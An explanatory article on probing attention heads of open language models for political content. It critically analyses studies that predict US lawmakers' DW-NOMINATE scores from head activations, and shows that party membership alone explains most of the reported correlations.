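# Probing attention heads and layers of large language models for political content

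## Attention heads, linear probes and measures of political position

Probing is a method for finding what information is in a neural network's activations, the numbers it computes on the way from input to output. A researcher runs the network on many labelled inputs, records the activations and trains a small separate model, the probe, to predict the labels from them, leaving the network unchanged. If the probe also predicts well for inputs outside its training set, the information can be decoded from the part of the network where the activations were recorded.

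Since 2025, researchers have trained probes on the internal activations of large language models to predict political labels, such as a politician's voting record or the party of a tweet's author. Some of the resulting claims are very specific, such as which of the 1,024 attention heads in Meta's Llama-2-7B-chat best predicts the ideology of US lawmakers. A high score shows that a probe can predict the label from the model's activations, but not whether it is detecting ideology, party or a correlated trait, or whether the model uses that information when it writes.

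### Inside a transformer layer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector for each one, called the residual stream. In Llama-2-7B this vector has 4,096 numbers. It starts as an encoding of the token and passes through 32 layers, each of which adds to it. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final token into probabilities for the next token.

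A layer has two parts. The first is a set of attention heads, parallel units that copy information from earlier tokens to the current one. The second is a feed-forward network, or MLP, which processes each token separately. Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, the study behind the 1,024-component claim, write the layer as follows, leaving out some normalisation steps:

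$$r_\ell = r_{\ell-1} + \sum_{h=1}^{H} Q_{\ell,h}\,x_{\ell,h} + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell\Big(r_{\ell-1} + \sum_{h=1}^{H} Q_{\ell,h}\,x_{\ell,h}\Big)$$

$$x_{\ell,h} = \mathrm{Attn}_{\ell,h}\big(P_{\ell,h}\,r_{\ell-1}\big)$$

Here $r_{\ell-1}$ is the residual stream as it enters layer $\ell$, and $H$ is the number of heads, 32 in Llama-2-7B. The matrix $P$ maps the stream from 4,096 dimensions to the head's 128. The attention step mixes these smaller vectors across tokens to produce the head activation $x$. The output matrix $Q$ then maps $x$ back to 4,096 dimensions, and the layer adds the result to the stream.

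*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the mixing in more detail. The head computes a "value" vector for every token so far and adds these vectors together, weighted by how well the current token matches each one. For example, in the text "In 2019, Susan Collins said that", if a head at the word "that" puts a weight of 0.9 on "Collins" and 0.1 on "said", its activation is 0.9 times the value vector of "Collins" plus 0.1 times that of "said". Information about a name can therefore reach the end of a sentence, where the studies of lawmakers record activations.

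The heads of a layer run in parallel and their contributions add up, so a researcher can examine one head without the others. Elhage and colleagues point out that information added to the residual stream stays there unless a later layer removes it. A probe on the stream at layer 15 may therefore detect information that layer 4 wrote, while a probe on a single head in layer 15 is limited to that head's output, though this may also include information from layer 4.

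Papers differ on which vector they mean by a head's activation. Kim and colleagues probe $x$, the vector before the output matrix. They took the method from *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023), which also probes $x$. More recent studies outside politics do the same, including *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (2026) and *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026). But in *Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, a replication of the lawmaker study, Nourji (2026) defines the head activation as the head's additive contribution to the residual stream, which is $Qx$, the vector after the output matrix.

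Whether a linear probe reads the vector before or after the matrix $Q$ makes only a limited difference. A probe with coefficients $\theta$ on the later vector computes $\theta^\top(Qx)$, which equals $(Q^\top\theta)^\top x$, a linear probe on the earlier vector with different coefficients. Anything linearly readable after the matrix was therefore already linearly readable before it, and nothing is lost unless the matrix maps some direction to zero. The scores can still shift somewhat, because the number of coefficients rises from 128 to 4,096, which changes the effect of the penalty that most of these studies put on large coefficients.

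Kim and colleagues number layers and heads from 1, whereas program code usually numbers them from 0. Their list of the best heads in the model Mistral-7B includes a head 32, which would not exist if they counted from 0, because each layer has only 32 heads. Their "layer 15, head 18" is therefore layer 14, head 17 in such code, and anyone who skips the conversion will test the wrong head.

### From probing layers to probing heads

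The first linear probes of this kind were used on image-recognition networks. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) trained a separate linear classifier on each layer of several such networks and compared the classifiers to thermometers placed at many points. In the ResNet-50 network, the probes' error fell almost steadily with depth, from 94% after the first block to 31% after the last.

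Alain and Bengio explain that result by arguing that the network rearranges information about the image into a form that a linear classifier can use, since a later layer cannot hold information that the earlier layers lacked. A probe score therefore measures how accessible the information is at one place in the network, and the information may still be present where the score is low. A high score does not prove that training put the information there, because even in a small, untrained digit-recognition network with random weights, the layers reduced the probes' error from 8% to 2%.

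Li and colleagues probed single attention heads instead of whole layers, and studied truthfulness instead of pictures. They ran 5,918 question-and-answer pairs from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, through LLaMA-7B and recorded the activations of every head at the last token. For each head, they trained a classifier on four fifths of the pairs to tell true answers from false ones, then measured its accuracy on the remaining fifth. Many heads scored about 50%, which is chance, while the best reached 83.3%. They then picked the most accurate heads (48 in their preferred setting) for steering, which means adding a chosen direction to the activations while the model generates text.

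Ranking heads by probe accuracy has not worked well for choosing which ones to steer. *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation* (2026) found almost no correlation between the probe rank of the top 256 heads and the effect of removing them. *COMPASS* (2026) found that steering the heads whose probes best decoded correctness cut Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on a mathematics test from 40.8% to 23.6%. Researchers still commonly probe individual heads to map where information is decodable.

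### Fitting and scoring a probe

Where Li and colleagues had true and false answers, Kim and colleagues had a number for each lawmaker, so they replaced the classifier with a regression. For $N$ inputs with head activations $x_i$ and labels $y_i$, ridge regression finds the coefficients $\theta$ that minimise

$$L(\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(y_i - \theta^\top x_i\big)^2 + \lambda\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

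The first term is the squared error of the predictions. The second is a penalty on large coefficients, and $\lambda$ sets its strength.

Suppose the activation were one number instead of 128, and there were only two lawmakers, one with activation 1 and score 0.5, the other with activation −1 and score −0.5. Without a penalty, the best coefficient is 0.5 and both predictions are exact. With $\lambda = 1$, the coefficient drops to 1/3 and the predictions shrink to 0.33 and −0.33. The penalty deliberately worsens the fit to the training data because, with 128 coefficients and only a few hundred lawmakers, a regression without it can fit chance patterns that do not hold for other lawmakers. Kim and colleagues tried values of $\lambda$ from 0 to 1,000 and chose 1, which raised the score of the best Llama-2 head from 0.818 to 0.854.

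Those scores come from lawmakers outside the training data. In two-fold cross-validation, the researcher splits the lawmakers at random into two halves, trains the probe on the first half and tests it on the second, then swaps the halves and averages the two correlations. Kim and colleagues used 552 names, so each half has 276.

The correlation in question is usually Spearman's, written ρ, which compares two rank orders. Say four lawmakers have true scores of −0.6, −0.2, 0.3 and 0.7, and the probe predicts −0.1, −0.3, 0.2 and 0.4. The true ranks are 1, 2, 3, 4 and the predicted ranks 2, 1, 3, 4. With $d_i$ for the difference between the two ranks of lawmaker $i$,

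$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 2}{4 \times 15} = 0.8$$

Spearman's ρ depends only on the order of the lawmakers, so it does not fall when ridge regression pulls the predictions towards zero. A probe that gets the distances between lawmakers right therefore scores no higher than one that gets only their order right.

When the label has two values, such as Democrat and Republican, researchers often report the AUC (area under the curve) instead. The AUC is the chance that the probe gives a random Republican item a higher score than a random Democratic one. If two Republican tweets score 0.9 and 0.4 and two Democratic tweets score 0.6 and 0.1, the Republican tweet scores higher in three of the four possible pairs (all except 0.4 against 0.6). The AUC is therefore 0.75, compared with 0.5 for random guessing.

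A model with 32 layers of 32 heads needs 32 × 32 = 1,024 of these probes. Each head needs its own set of coefficients because it has its own matrices and thus its own 128-dimensional space, so the tenth number in one head's activation has no relation to the tenth number in another's. Nourji's Qwen-2.5-7B has 28 layers of 28 heads, and therefore needs 784 probes. A researcher could also join all the activations into one long vector and train a single probe on it. Li and colleagues tried this and reached 84.4%, only slightly above the 83.3% of their best single head. The joint probe measures how well all the heads predict together, while the separate scores can be drawn as a head map, a table of scores for every head in every layer.

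### DW-NOMINATE and the other political labels

A probe can be no better than the labels it is trained on, which for US lawmakers are usually DW-NOMINATE scores. The political scientists Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal developed this family of scores from the 1980s onwards. The scores are based only on recorded votes in Congress, not on speeches or the content of bills.

In NOMINATE, every legislator has a preferred position, or "ideal point", on a line or a plane, and every vote has one position for "yea" and another for "nay". A legislator usually votes for the nearer of the two, with some room for error. Everson, Valelly and Wiseman illustrate this in *NOMINATE and American Political History* with a legislature of three members, A, B and C. On the first vote, A and B vote yea and C votes nay. On the second, A votes yea and B and C vote nay. The order A, B, C fits both votes, since the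 first divides B from C and the second divides A from B. On a scale from −1 to 1, A would end up near −1, B near 0 and C near 1.

With 435 House members and hundreds of votes, the positions can't be calculated by hand. The algorithm uses maximum likelihood estimation. It starts from a set of positions and calculates how probable the actual yeas and nays would be given those positions. It then adjusts the positions to make the recorded votes more probable, and stops when no small change improves the result. Votes on which fewer than 2.5% of members were in the minority are excluded, because near-unanimous votes reveal little about members' relative positions. Everson and colleagues stress that the results are estimates within a model and not "true values" of anything real.

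Voteview's *About the project*, from the academic group that publishes the scores, compares them to a road map on which legislators with similar voting records are close together. The first dimension, which the probing studies use, runs from liberal (−1) to conservative (1). Voteview's *Data* (2021) says people often interpret it as economic liberalism and conservatism. The second dimension reflects disputes that split the parties internally in some periods, such as slavery and civil rights.

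The "D" in DW-NOMINATE stands for "dynamic", and the version described in Voteview's *Description of NOMINATE Data* (2004) allowed a legislator's position to drift over time. The NOMINATE scores that Voteview now publishes assume one fixed position for a whole career. Someone who sat in both the 106th and the 116th Congress will normally have the same score in each, so a probing study that covers several Congresses is partly testing the same people with the same labels. The 2004 scores also did not allow comparisons between the House and the Senate. In *"Common Space" DW-NOMINATE Scores With Bootstrapped Standard Errors*, Carroll, Lewis and colleagues (2015) scaled the two chambers as one legislature, using 650 people who had served in both as the link. A study needs a joint scale to put representatives, senators and the president in one ranking, as Kim and colleagues do.

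The scores can also diverge from what most people would call ideology. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat on the left of the party, has a first-dimension score of −0.330 in Voteview's analysis of the 116th Congress, the same Congress that Kim and colleagues probed. She ranks only 29th most liberal of 56 new Democrats because she cast a handful of protest votes with the Republicans against nearly all of her own party, which the model counts as conservative. Anthony Fowler and Jeffrey Lewis have since built a model that allows for protest votes. It moves Ocasio-Cortez and her allies from between 56th and 187th most liberal in the House to six of the top seven places, according to the University of Chicago's *Roll-call votes may understate polarization in Congress, study finds*. A probe that correctly picked up her public reputation would be rated less accurate when measured against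 the standard score.

Other studies and side experiments use other labels. For news outlets, Kim and colleagues used ratings from Ad Fontes Media, a company whose panels of at least three analysts, balanced between left, centre and right, place individual articles on a left–right scale. For 411 political parties around the world, they used left–right scores that the Manifesto Project derives from election programmes. Nourji used scores for 695 members of the European Parliament, which the political scientists Simon Hix, Abdul Noury and Gérard Roland had estimated from votes with the NOMINATE method. Studies of tweets mostly use only the author's party. That label is easy to get and hard to dispute, but it gives Susan Collins, a moderate Republican senator, the same value as Rand Paul.

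## A map of 1,024 heads from the names of US lawmakers

Kim and colleagues prompted each model for a statement by a named person, described as "a politician in the United States", and began the assistant's reply with "In 2019, [NAME] said that". The prompt doesn't mention a party, state or policy. Any information a probe finds about voting records must therefore come from what the model learned in training, or from the name itself, which can hint at a person's gender or ethnicity.

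The 552 names cover the president and everyone who served in the 116th Congress (2019 to 2021). They include 449 representatives and non-voting delegates and 102 senators, slightly more than the number of seats because some seats changed hands during the term. The researchers chose this Congress because Llama-2's pre-training data run until September 2022, late enough to include text about its members.

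Kim and colleagues ran all 552 prompts through three open models, each with about 7 billion parameters and 32 layers of 32 heads: Llama-2-7b-chat, Mistral-7b-instruct, and Vicuna-7b, a version of Llama-2 further trained on conversations. They do not specify the token at which they record activations. In studies that reuse the prompt, Nourji records them at the last token, the word "that", as does Zhang (2026) in *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models*. By then the model has processed the name twice and is about to start writing the statement.

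### One lawmaker from prompt to score

Max Rose, a New York Democrat, entered the House in 2019. *Why are Ocasio-Cortez, Omar, Pressley, and Tlaib estimated to be moderates* (Lewis, 2026) lists his first-dimension score as −0.176, among the most moderate of that year's new Democrats.

To get a prediction for Rose, the researcher puts his name into the prompt and runs it through Llama-2. At the word "that", head 18 in layer 15 produces 128 numbers. The probe for this head has 128 coefficients, which come from the half of the lawmakers that does not include Rose. It multiplies each number by its coefficient and adds up the products. With three made-up numbers instead of 128, say an activation of (0.5, −1.0, 0.2) and coefficients of (0.1, 0.2, −0.3), the prediction is

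$$0.5 \times 0.1 + (-1.0) \times 0.2 + 0.2 \times (-0.3) = -0.21$$

This would be close to Rose's real score. The researcher does the same for the other 275 people in his half and calculates Spearman's ρ. The best head's ρ of 0.854 corresponds to a difference of about 43 places (as a root mean square) between the predicted and true positions of the 276 lawmakers, compared with 113 places for a random order. Each party fills roughly 138 places, so the typical error is almost a third of the places one party fills.

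### Where the best heads are

Kim and colleagues repeated this for every head and drew the scores as a heatmap. Many heads in layers 10 to 20 reach about 0.8. The highest-scoring heads are head 18 of layer 15 in Llama-2 (0.854), head 3 of layer 16 in Mistral (0.846) and head 8 of layer 24 in Vicuna (0.861).

The top heads have similar scores. In Llama-2, the tenth-best head scores 0.837, which is 0.017 below the best, and in Vicuna the difference is 0.012. Another random split of the lawmakers could easily change their order. The map is therefore stronger evidence that many heads carry information about lawmakers' positions than it is for any claim about a single head.

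In their abstract, Kim and colleagues say the most predictive heads are mainly in the middle layers. This describes Llama-2 well, where nine of the top ten are in layers 14 to 18. In Mistral, seven of the top ten are in that range, and the others are in layers 11, 22 and 27. The description fits Vicuna less well. Its two best heads are in layers 24 and 22, and half of its top ten are in layer 22 or later, with one as late as layer 29.

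Vicuna and Llama-2 share four of their ten best heads: layer 14, head 26; layer 16, head 11; layer 17, head 20; and layer 26, head 5. Two random sets of ten heads out of 1,024 would share 0.1 heads on average, so the rankings are not just noise. But Vicuna's training started from Llama-2's weights, so its results are not independent confirmation. Llama-2's best head, layer 15, head 18, is missing from Vicuna's top ten. Mistral and Llama-2 share none of their top ten heads, but we can conclude little from this because nothing in separate training would make heads with the same number do the same task.

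Nourji repeated the experiment on the same Congress and also got 0.854 for the best head in Llama-2. The best heads in two newer models scored 0.881 (Llama-3.1-8B) and 0.833 (Qwen-2.5-7B). Nourji places the high scores in the "middle-to-upper" layers of all three models, a description that also fits Vicuna better than "middle" does.

Kim and colleagues repeat the experiment on Gemma-2-2b, a smaller Google model, to show that the result is not limited to the Llama family. They again find the most predictive heads in the middle layers, but they show only a heatmap, with no score for the best head. The heatmap's layer axis runs to 32, although Gemma-2-2b has 26 layers, so the peak's exact layer is unclear.

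### Is the information linear?

Kim and colleagues count a concept as linearly represented if a linear probe predicts it accurately and a more flexible probe does no better. They compared their linear probe, a ridge regression, with a small neural network trained on the head activations. The network can also fit curves and combinations of the 128 numbers. They then trained the linear probe on changed labels, once cubing each DW-NOMINATE score $y$ and once replacing it with $\sin(10y)$.

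The table gives the results for the best heads, including R², the share of the variation in the labels that the predictions account for. An R² of 1 means the predictions are perfect, and 0 means they are no better than predicting the average for everyone. Unlike ρ, R² also depends on the distances between lawmakers.

| | Llama-2 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, ρ | 0.854 | 0.846 | 0.861 |
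| Neural network probe, ρ | 0.855 | 0.838 | 0.872 |
| Linear probe, cubed scores, ρ | 0.842 | 0.841 | 0.860 |
| Linear probe, sine of scores, ρ | 0.551 | 0.534 | 0.558 |
| Linear probe, R² | 0.821 | 0.832 | 0.830 |
| Linear probe, cubed scores, R² | 0.613 | 0.601 | 0.626 |
| Linear probe, sine of scores, R² | 0.298 | 0.260 | 0.303 |

The neural network gains 0.011 in Vicuna, loses 0.008 in Mistral and makes almost no difference in Llama-2. A linear probe therefore seems to miss little that would help predict these scores. However, a neural network usually needs more data than a regression to find a curved pattern, and half of the lawmakers is only 276 people.

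The labels also make the task easy for a linear probe, because US lawmakers fall into two separate groups. In an updated analysis, Pew Research Center's *The polarization in today's Congress has roots that go back decades* (2014) reports that House Democrats averaged about −0.38 and House Republicans about 0.51 in the 117th Congress. Every Democrat has been to the left of every Republican in the House since 2002 and in the Senate since 2004. A linear probe can separate the two parties even if the positions within each party are not arranged linearly. Party alone ranks the lawmakers about as well as the best head does.

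Cubing the scores keeps the lawmakers in order but changes the distances between them. Scores of 0.2 and 0.4 become 0.008 and 0.064, while 0.9 becomes 0.729. As expected, ρ hardly changes. R² falls from about 0.82 to 0.61, which looks like evidence that the activations follow the original scale and not only the lawmakers' order.

But a probe that detected only party would show a similar fall. For example, if two Democrats have scores of −0.5 and −0.25, two Republicans have scores of 0.35 and 0.65, and the probe predicts the party average for each member, its R² is 0.91. If the scores are cubed and the probe predicts the new party averages, its R² is 0.62, because cubing pushes the more extreme members of a party away from the rest, and a probe that detects only party cannot identify those members. The cubic test therefore cannot distinguish a probe that detects degrees of conservatism from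 one that detects party.

The sine labels also destroy the left–right order. Between −1 and 1, $\sin(10y)$ goes up and down about three times, so lawmakers with very different scores can get the same label. Max Rose gets −0.98, and Sylvia Garcia of Texas, the most liberal of the new Democrats at −0.771, gets −0.99. A Democrat at the party average of −0.38 gets 0.61. The low scores on this test show that a linear probe on 128 numbers cannot fit arbitrary labels, and it does better with labels that follow the left–right order.

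A ρ of about 0.55 is far above the 0.15 that Kim and colleagues got after randomly shuffling the scores. Party can explain at least part of the difference. The sine label averages 0.61 for Democrats and −0.93 for Republicans, so a probe that detects party can partly predict it. None of these tests measures how well a probe ranks members within a party.

### News outlets, foreign parties and pictures

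Kim and colleagues point out that DW-NOMINATE scores are probably in the pre-training data, so in all of these tests the probes might be reading out memorised scores. Testing on held-out lawmakers does not rule this out, because the model could have memorised their scores too. The researchers therefore applied the probes, without retraining them, to subjects that have no DW-NOMINATE score, and averaged the predictions of the 32 best heads. On the lawmakers, this average scored 0.870 in Llama-2, 0.864 in Mistral and 0.885 in Vicuna.

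The main test used 400 popular US news outlets with ratings from Ad Fontes Media. The prompt asked for a statement from a US news source, and the answer began with the outlet's name and "reported that". The predictions correlated with the ratings at 0.798 in Llama-2, 0.764 in Mistral and 0.720 in Vicuna, which had done best of the three on lawmakers. An appendix gives 0.765 for Llama-2 without explaining the difference.

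This result is better evidence of a general left–right direction than any result on lawmakers, because both the subjects and the labelling method are new. Memorised roll-call scores cannot directly explain it. The direction could still represent party, since a model may well associate Fox News with Republicans and MSNBC with Democrats. The probes also mainly recover the outlets' order. The ratings range from −1 to 1, but Llama-2's predictions lie roughly between −0.4 and 0.4 and Mistral's between about −0.2 and 0.6, so a probe's output for an outlet cannot be used as a DW-NOMINATE score.

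The correlation with the Manifesto Project's scores drops to 0.531 for the 411 parties outside the US, which Kim and colleagues tested only in Llama-2. It is 0.920 in New Zealand, 0.916 in Australia, 0.883 in Canada and 0.845 in the United Kingdom, but weak or negative in some other countries. A negative correlation means the probe tends to put a country's left-wing parties to the right of its right-wing ones.

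The results for single countries need some caution because each may be based on only a few parties. With five parties, a ranking that swaps two neighbours still gets a ρ of 0.9, and one more mistake can lower it a lot. The four countries for which Kim and colleagues report strong results are all mainly English-speaking. Llama-2 may contain more information about their parties, or their politics may be closer to the American left–right divide. The test cannot separate these explanations because it applies a probe trained on US lawmakers to foreign subjects.

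To avoid relying on the American direction, Nourji trained new probes on members of the European Parliament who served between 1999 and 2004. The best heads reached 0.415 in Llama-2, 0.667 in Llama-3.1 and 0.458 in Qwen-2.5, far below the results for Congress. The American direction is therefore not the only reason for weak results abroad, since even probes trained on these politicians recover less information about them.

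Probes for the US Congresses of the same years scored between 0.798 and 0.874, so the age of the data is not the main reason either. Nourji suggests that members of the European Parliament appear less often in English-language training text, and that European left and right may not match American left and right. The heads that did well on Congress also tended to do well on the European Parliament, with a correlation of 0.85 to 0.92 between the two rankings.

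Zhang used probes trained on the names of members of the 116th Congress to score images in Qwen3-VL, a model that processes both text and images. For official portraits of 550 of the members, the average score of a portrait's image tokens correlated with the member's DW-NOMINATE score at 0.54. For 1,367 images that members of Congress had posted on Twitter, the correlation per member was 0.58.

Zhang notes that the model may simply recognise some of the faces. The portraits also show the same people whose names were used to train the probes, so they test whether the direction carries over from names to faces but not whether it carries over to new people. The Twitter images have a similar weakness, although they include rallies, graphics and memes as well as faces.

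### Reading essays token by token

A probe can also score text as the model writes it. Kim and colleagues asked each model for 90 essays, ten on each of nine issues such as abortion, immigration and gun control, without requesting a political viewpoint. At every new token, they multiplied the head's activation by the lawmaker probe's coefficients and coloured the token blue for a liberal result or red for a conservative one.

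In the example essays by Mistral, coloured using the probe for layer 16, head 1, the colours mostly match what a reader would expect. The passage "a woman has the right to make decisions about her own body" is blue, and "immigration can cause problems" is red. Several essays present one side and then the other, and the colours change with the side. The probe's output seems to follow the view the model is describing at that point, which need not be the slant of the whole essay.

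Kim and colleagues judged these results only by eye and left a systematic evaluation to future work. They had no human ratings of individual sentences to compare with the colours, and they did not count how often the colours were wrong. It is therefore hard to tell whether the probe responds to a sentence's political position or to words that one side uses more often. A test could use sentences that express a conservative view in typically liberal vocabulary, and the reverse.

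The researchers also averaged the scores over all tokens, using the 96 best heads. The mean was 0.143 for Mistral, 0.054 for Llama-2 and 0.048 for Vicuna, and they take this as a possible sign that Mistral skews conservative. But the zero point is doubtful, because the probes learned their scale from activations at the end of one fixed sentence about a politician, and activations in the middle of an essay may differ for non-political reasons. All three probe averages are slightly conservative, whereas GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, placed all three models on the liberal side when it rated other texts they had written on the same issues without steering.

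## Party, name or ideology: what the lawmaker probes read

A probe could reach a high ρ by detecting only party, because the two parties in Congress do not overlap on the left–right scale. The model could infer the person's party from facts it learned about them or from hints in the name.

### How well party alone predicts the ranking

Neither Kim and colleagues nor Nourji reports how well party alone would rank the lawmakers, but we can calculate it if we assume that the two parties are the same size and that every Democrat is to the left of every Republican.

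With four lawmakers, the true ranks are 1, 2, 3 and 4. A predictor that uses only party gives the two Democrats the same score, so each gets the average of their ranks, 1.5, and each Republican gets 3.5. With ties, ρ is the ordinary correlation between the two lists of ranks, which here is 0.894.

For a whole Congress, divide each rank by the number of lawmakers, so that the ranks run evenly from 0 to 1. Their variance is then 1/12. If Democrats make up a share $p$ of the lawmakers and Republicans a share $q = 1 - p$, the Democrats fill the places from 0 to $p$, with an average of $p/2$. The Republicans fill the places from $p$ to 1, with an average of $(1+p)/2$. These averages are always 1/2 apart, so the variance between the parties is $pq/4$, and ρ is the square root of its share of the total variance:

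$$\rho_{\text{party}} = \sqrt{\frac{pq/4}{1/12}} = \sqrt{3pq}$$

If the two parties are the same size, this is √0.75, or about 0.866. Party membership alone would therefore rank the 116th Congress better than the best attention head in any of Kim and colleagues' three models.

This does not mean that the heads contain nothing beyond party. A party-only predictor never puts two Democrats in the wrong order, because it gives them the same rank. A probe outputs a different number for nearly every lawmaker, so it also produces an order within each party, which can be wrong. Suppose the probe separates the parties perfectly, and the correlation between true and predicted ranks is $r_D$ among Democrats and $r_R$ among Republicans. Then

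$$\rho = 3pq + p^3 r_D + q^3 r_R$$

The first term comes from the difference between the parties. Among Democrats, the true and predicted ranks both cover a stretch of length $p$, so each has a variance of $p^2/12$, and their covariance is $r_D\,p^2/12$. Democrats are a share $p$ of all lawmakers, which gives $p^3 r_D$ after dividing by the total variance of 1/12. The Republican term works the same way. For equal parties, with $r$ as the average of the two within-party correlations, the formula becomes

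$$\rho = 0.75 + 0.25\,r$$

A probe that separates the parties perfectly but orders the lawmakers within each party at random therefore scores 0.75. To match the party-only predictor's 0.866, a probe with perfect party separation would also need a within-party correlation of about 0.46. The table applies the formula to the best heads for the 116th Congress, including those from the two newer models that Nourji tested.

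| Model | Best head, ρ | Implied within-party correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 0.854 | 0.42 |
| Mistral | 0.846 | 0.38 |
| Vicuna | 0.861 | 0.44 |
| Llama-3.1 | 0.881 | 0.52 |
| Qwen-2.5 | 0.833 | 0.33 |

A within-party correlation of 0.42 is modest. If the scores within a party roughly follow a bell curve, the probe would put two random members of the same party in the right order about 64% of the time, versus 50% for guessing. Averaging the 32 best heads helps a little. Llama-2's overall correlation of 0.870 implies 0.48 within parties, and Vicuna's 0.885 implies 0.54.

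These values are minimums, because they assume that the probe never confuses the parties. If it placed a random 5% of each party among the other party's members, the parties' average predicted ranks would be 0.45 apart instead of 0.5, and a ρ of 0.854 would require a within-party correlation of about 0.57. On the other hand, each value belongs to the best of about a thousand heads, which Kim and colleagues and Nourji picked using the same lawmakers. When Kim and colleagues shuffled the scores, the best head still reached about 0.15, so some of the 0.42 may also be luck.

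Under this formula, a head can raise its score from 0 to 0.75 just by separating the parties better. To score above 0.75, it must also order members within a party. Most of the contrast in a heatmap of head scores that runs from 0 to 0.85 could therefore reflect how well each head separates Democrats from Republicans.

### Checking the assumptions

The parties were nearly equal in size. *Membership of the 116th Congress*, a Congressional Research Service profile (Manning, 2020), lists 237 Democrats and 197 Republicans in the House near the end of the term. The Senate had 52 Republicans, 46 Democrats and two independents who sat with the Democrats. Including the president, there were 285 people on the Democratic side and 250 on the Republican side. Using these counts instead of an equal split lowers the party-only ρ from 0.866 to 0.864 and leaves the within-party correlation for Llama-2's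 best head at 0.42.

The assumption that the parties don't overlap also holds well, as the Pew Research Center analysis showed. *Polarization in Congress* (Lewis, 2026) defines overlap for Voteview as the share of members who are Republicans to the left of the most conservative Democrat or Democrats to the right of the most liberal Republican. Both analyses treat each chamber separately, but Kim and colleagues ranked the two together, so a moderate senator could still overlap with the other party's representatives. A few such cases near the middle would hardly change ρ.

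A few lawmakers do not fit into two parties. Justin Amash of Michigan left the Republicans in mid-2019 and then mostly sat with neither party. Members who switch parties can also get a second identification number and a new score, according to Voteview's *Member Ideology Data*, so one person may appear with two labels. These cases are too rare among the 552 lawmakers to affect the comparison much.

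The heads do not clearly outperform party on R² either. If the party averages are −0.38 and 0.51, as in the next House, and members' scores have a standard deviation of 0.21 around their party's average, predicting that average for each member gives an R² of 0.82, the same as Llama-2's best head. A smaller spread gives a higher R². Even a moderate such as Max Rose is only 0.20 from the Democratic average, so the typical spread is probably smaller than 0.21 and party alone probably predicts scores better than the head.

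### The missing test within parties

The direct test is to calculate ρ separately for Democrats and Republicans. Neither Kim and colleagues nor Nourji reports this, although they could have calculated it from the predictions they already had. Nourji lists party-controlled analyses among the additional checks that a stronger claim would need.

A very high overall correlation can hide weaker results within a party. *Graph-Augmented LLMs for Swiss MP Ideology Prediction* (2026) compared ideology scores that a language model produced in its output with scores based on votes. Across 225 Swiss members of parliament, the two correlated at 0.963 (an ordinary correlation, not Spearman's). But the model rated Social Democrats further right than their votes suggested, and it captured the differences among them less well than those within other parties. The study did not examine activations, so it doesn't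 show how the probes would do.

A within-party test would also depend more on the quality of the labels. Ocasio-Cortez's misleadingly moderate score matters little for the overall ρ, because it still puts her on the Democratic side. Among Democrats alone, a low correlation could mean either that the activations lack information about ideology or that roll-call scores measure it poorly. A second measure, such as Fowler and Lewis's model, would help distinguish these explanations.

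Another way to isolate party is to shuffle the scores within each party and train the probes again. Every Democrat would still have a Democrat's score, but it would come from a random colleague. If the best head then reached close to 0.75, compared with 0.854 for the real labels, the difference would measure what the probe gains from information about individual members. The shuffles that Kim and colleagues and Nourji used mix the scores across all lawmakers, which removes the link to party as well as to individual members.

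### Four Congresses and the European Parliament

Nourji's computer science thesis at Brown University also covers three Congresses from 1999 to 2005, the European Parliament over the same years, and a control with a non-political prompt. The table gives the best head's ρ for each.

| | Llama-2 | Llama-3.1 | Qwen-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 116th Congress (2019–2021) | 0.854 | 0.881 | 0.833 |
| 106th Congress (1999–2001) | 0.828 | 0.874 | 0.813 |
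| 107th Congress (2001–2003) | 0.830 | 0.866 | 0.798 |
| 108th Congress (2003–2005) | 0.839 | 0.870 | 0.809 |
| European Parliament (1999–2004) | 0.415 | 0.667 | 0.458 |
| 116th Congress, reversing the name | 0.771 | 0.682 | 0.692 |

Llama-3.1's score of 0.881 is the only single-head result for the 116th Congress that beats the party-only baseline of 0.866. This is the best evidence so far that one head carries information about a lawmaker's position within their party, though the margin is small and Nourji, too, picked the head from 1,024 candidates.

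The European Parliament has several political groups instead of two parties, so the same baseline does not apply. But 57.1% of its members have scores above zero, and a predictor that used only whether each score is above or below zero would reach √(3 × 0.571 × 0.429), or 0.857. The best heads fall far short of this. Unlike in Congress, the probes often fail even to identify whether a member is on the left or the right.

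The probes for the European Parliament also fit chance patterns more than those for Congress. Nourji compared how well the best head's probe ranked the half of the people it was trained on with how well it ranked the other half. The differences in ρ were 0.010 to 0.023 for the 116th Congress. For the European Parliament, they were 0.133 in Llama-2, 0.075 in Llama-3.1 and 0.169 in Qwen. We would expect a small difference for Congress if most of the score there comes from a split between two groups, which a probe can learn from relatively few examples.

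Nationality may account for part of the European scores. The members came from 15 countries, and a name such as Giovanni or Jürgen suggests which one. If some countries sent more right-wing members than others, a probe could score above zero by detecting nationality. Nourji recommends analysing each country separately, which would remove this possibility and show whether the models do better for countries that appear more often in English-language text.

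### Reversing a lawmaker's name

The last row of Nourji's table comes from a control that removes the political context. Nourji asked the model to reverse the characters in a lawmaker's name and output only the result. The prompt does not mention politics, the United States or a statement. Nourji recorded the activations just before the answer began, then trained new probes on them with the lawmakers' real DW-NOMINATE scores.

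The best heads still reached between 0.682 and 0.771, so information about the lawmakers' politics can be decoded even when the task doesn't require it. A probe that identified the party of about 95% of members and ordered the members within each party at random would score about 0.68, so this control does not show that the activations contain anything beyond party.

The result from the reversal task also counts against the idea that the original probes detect a viewpoint the model adopts to write as the lawmaker, because in that task the model has no statement to write. A simpler explanation is that the name brings up facts about the person, including their party, and that some of these facts reach the end of the prompt whatever the task.

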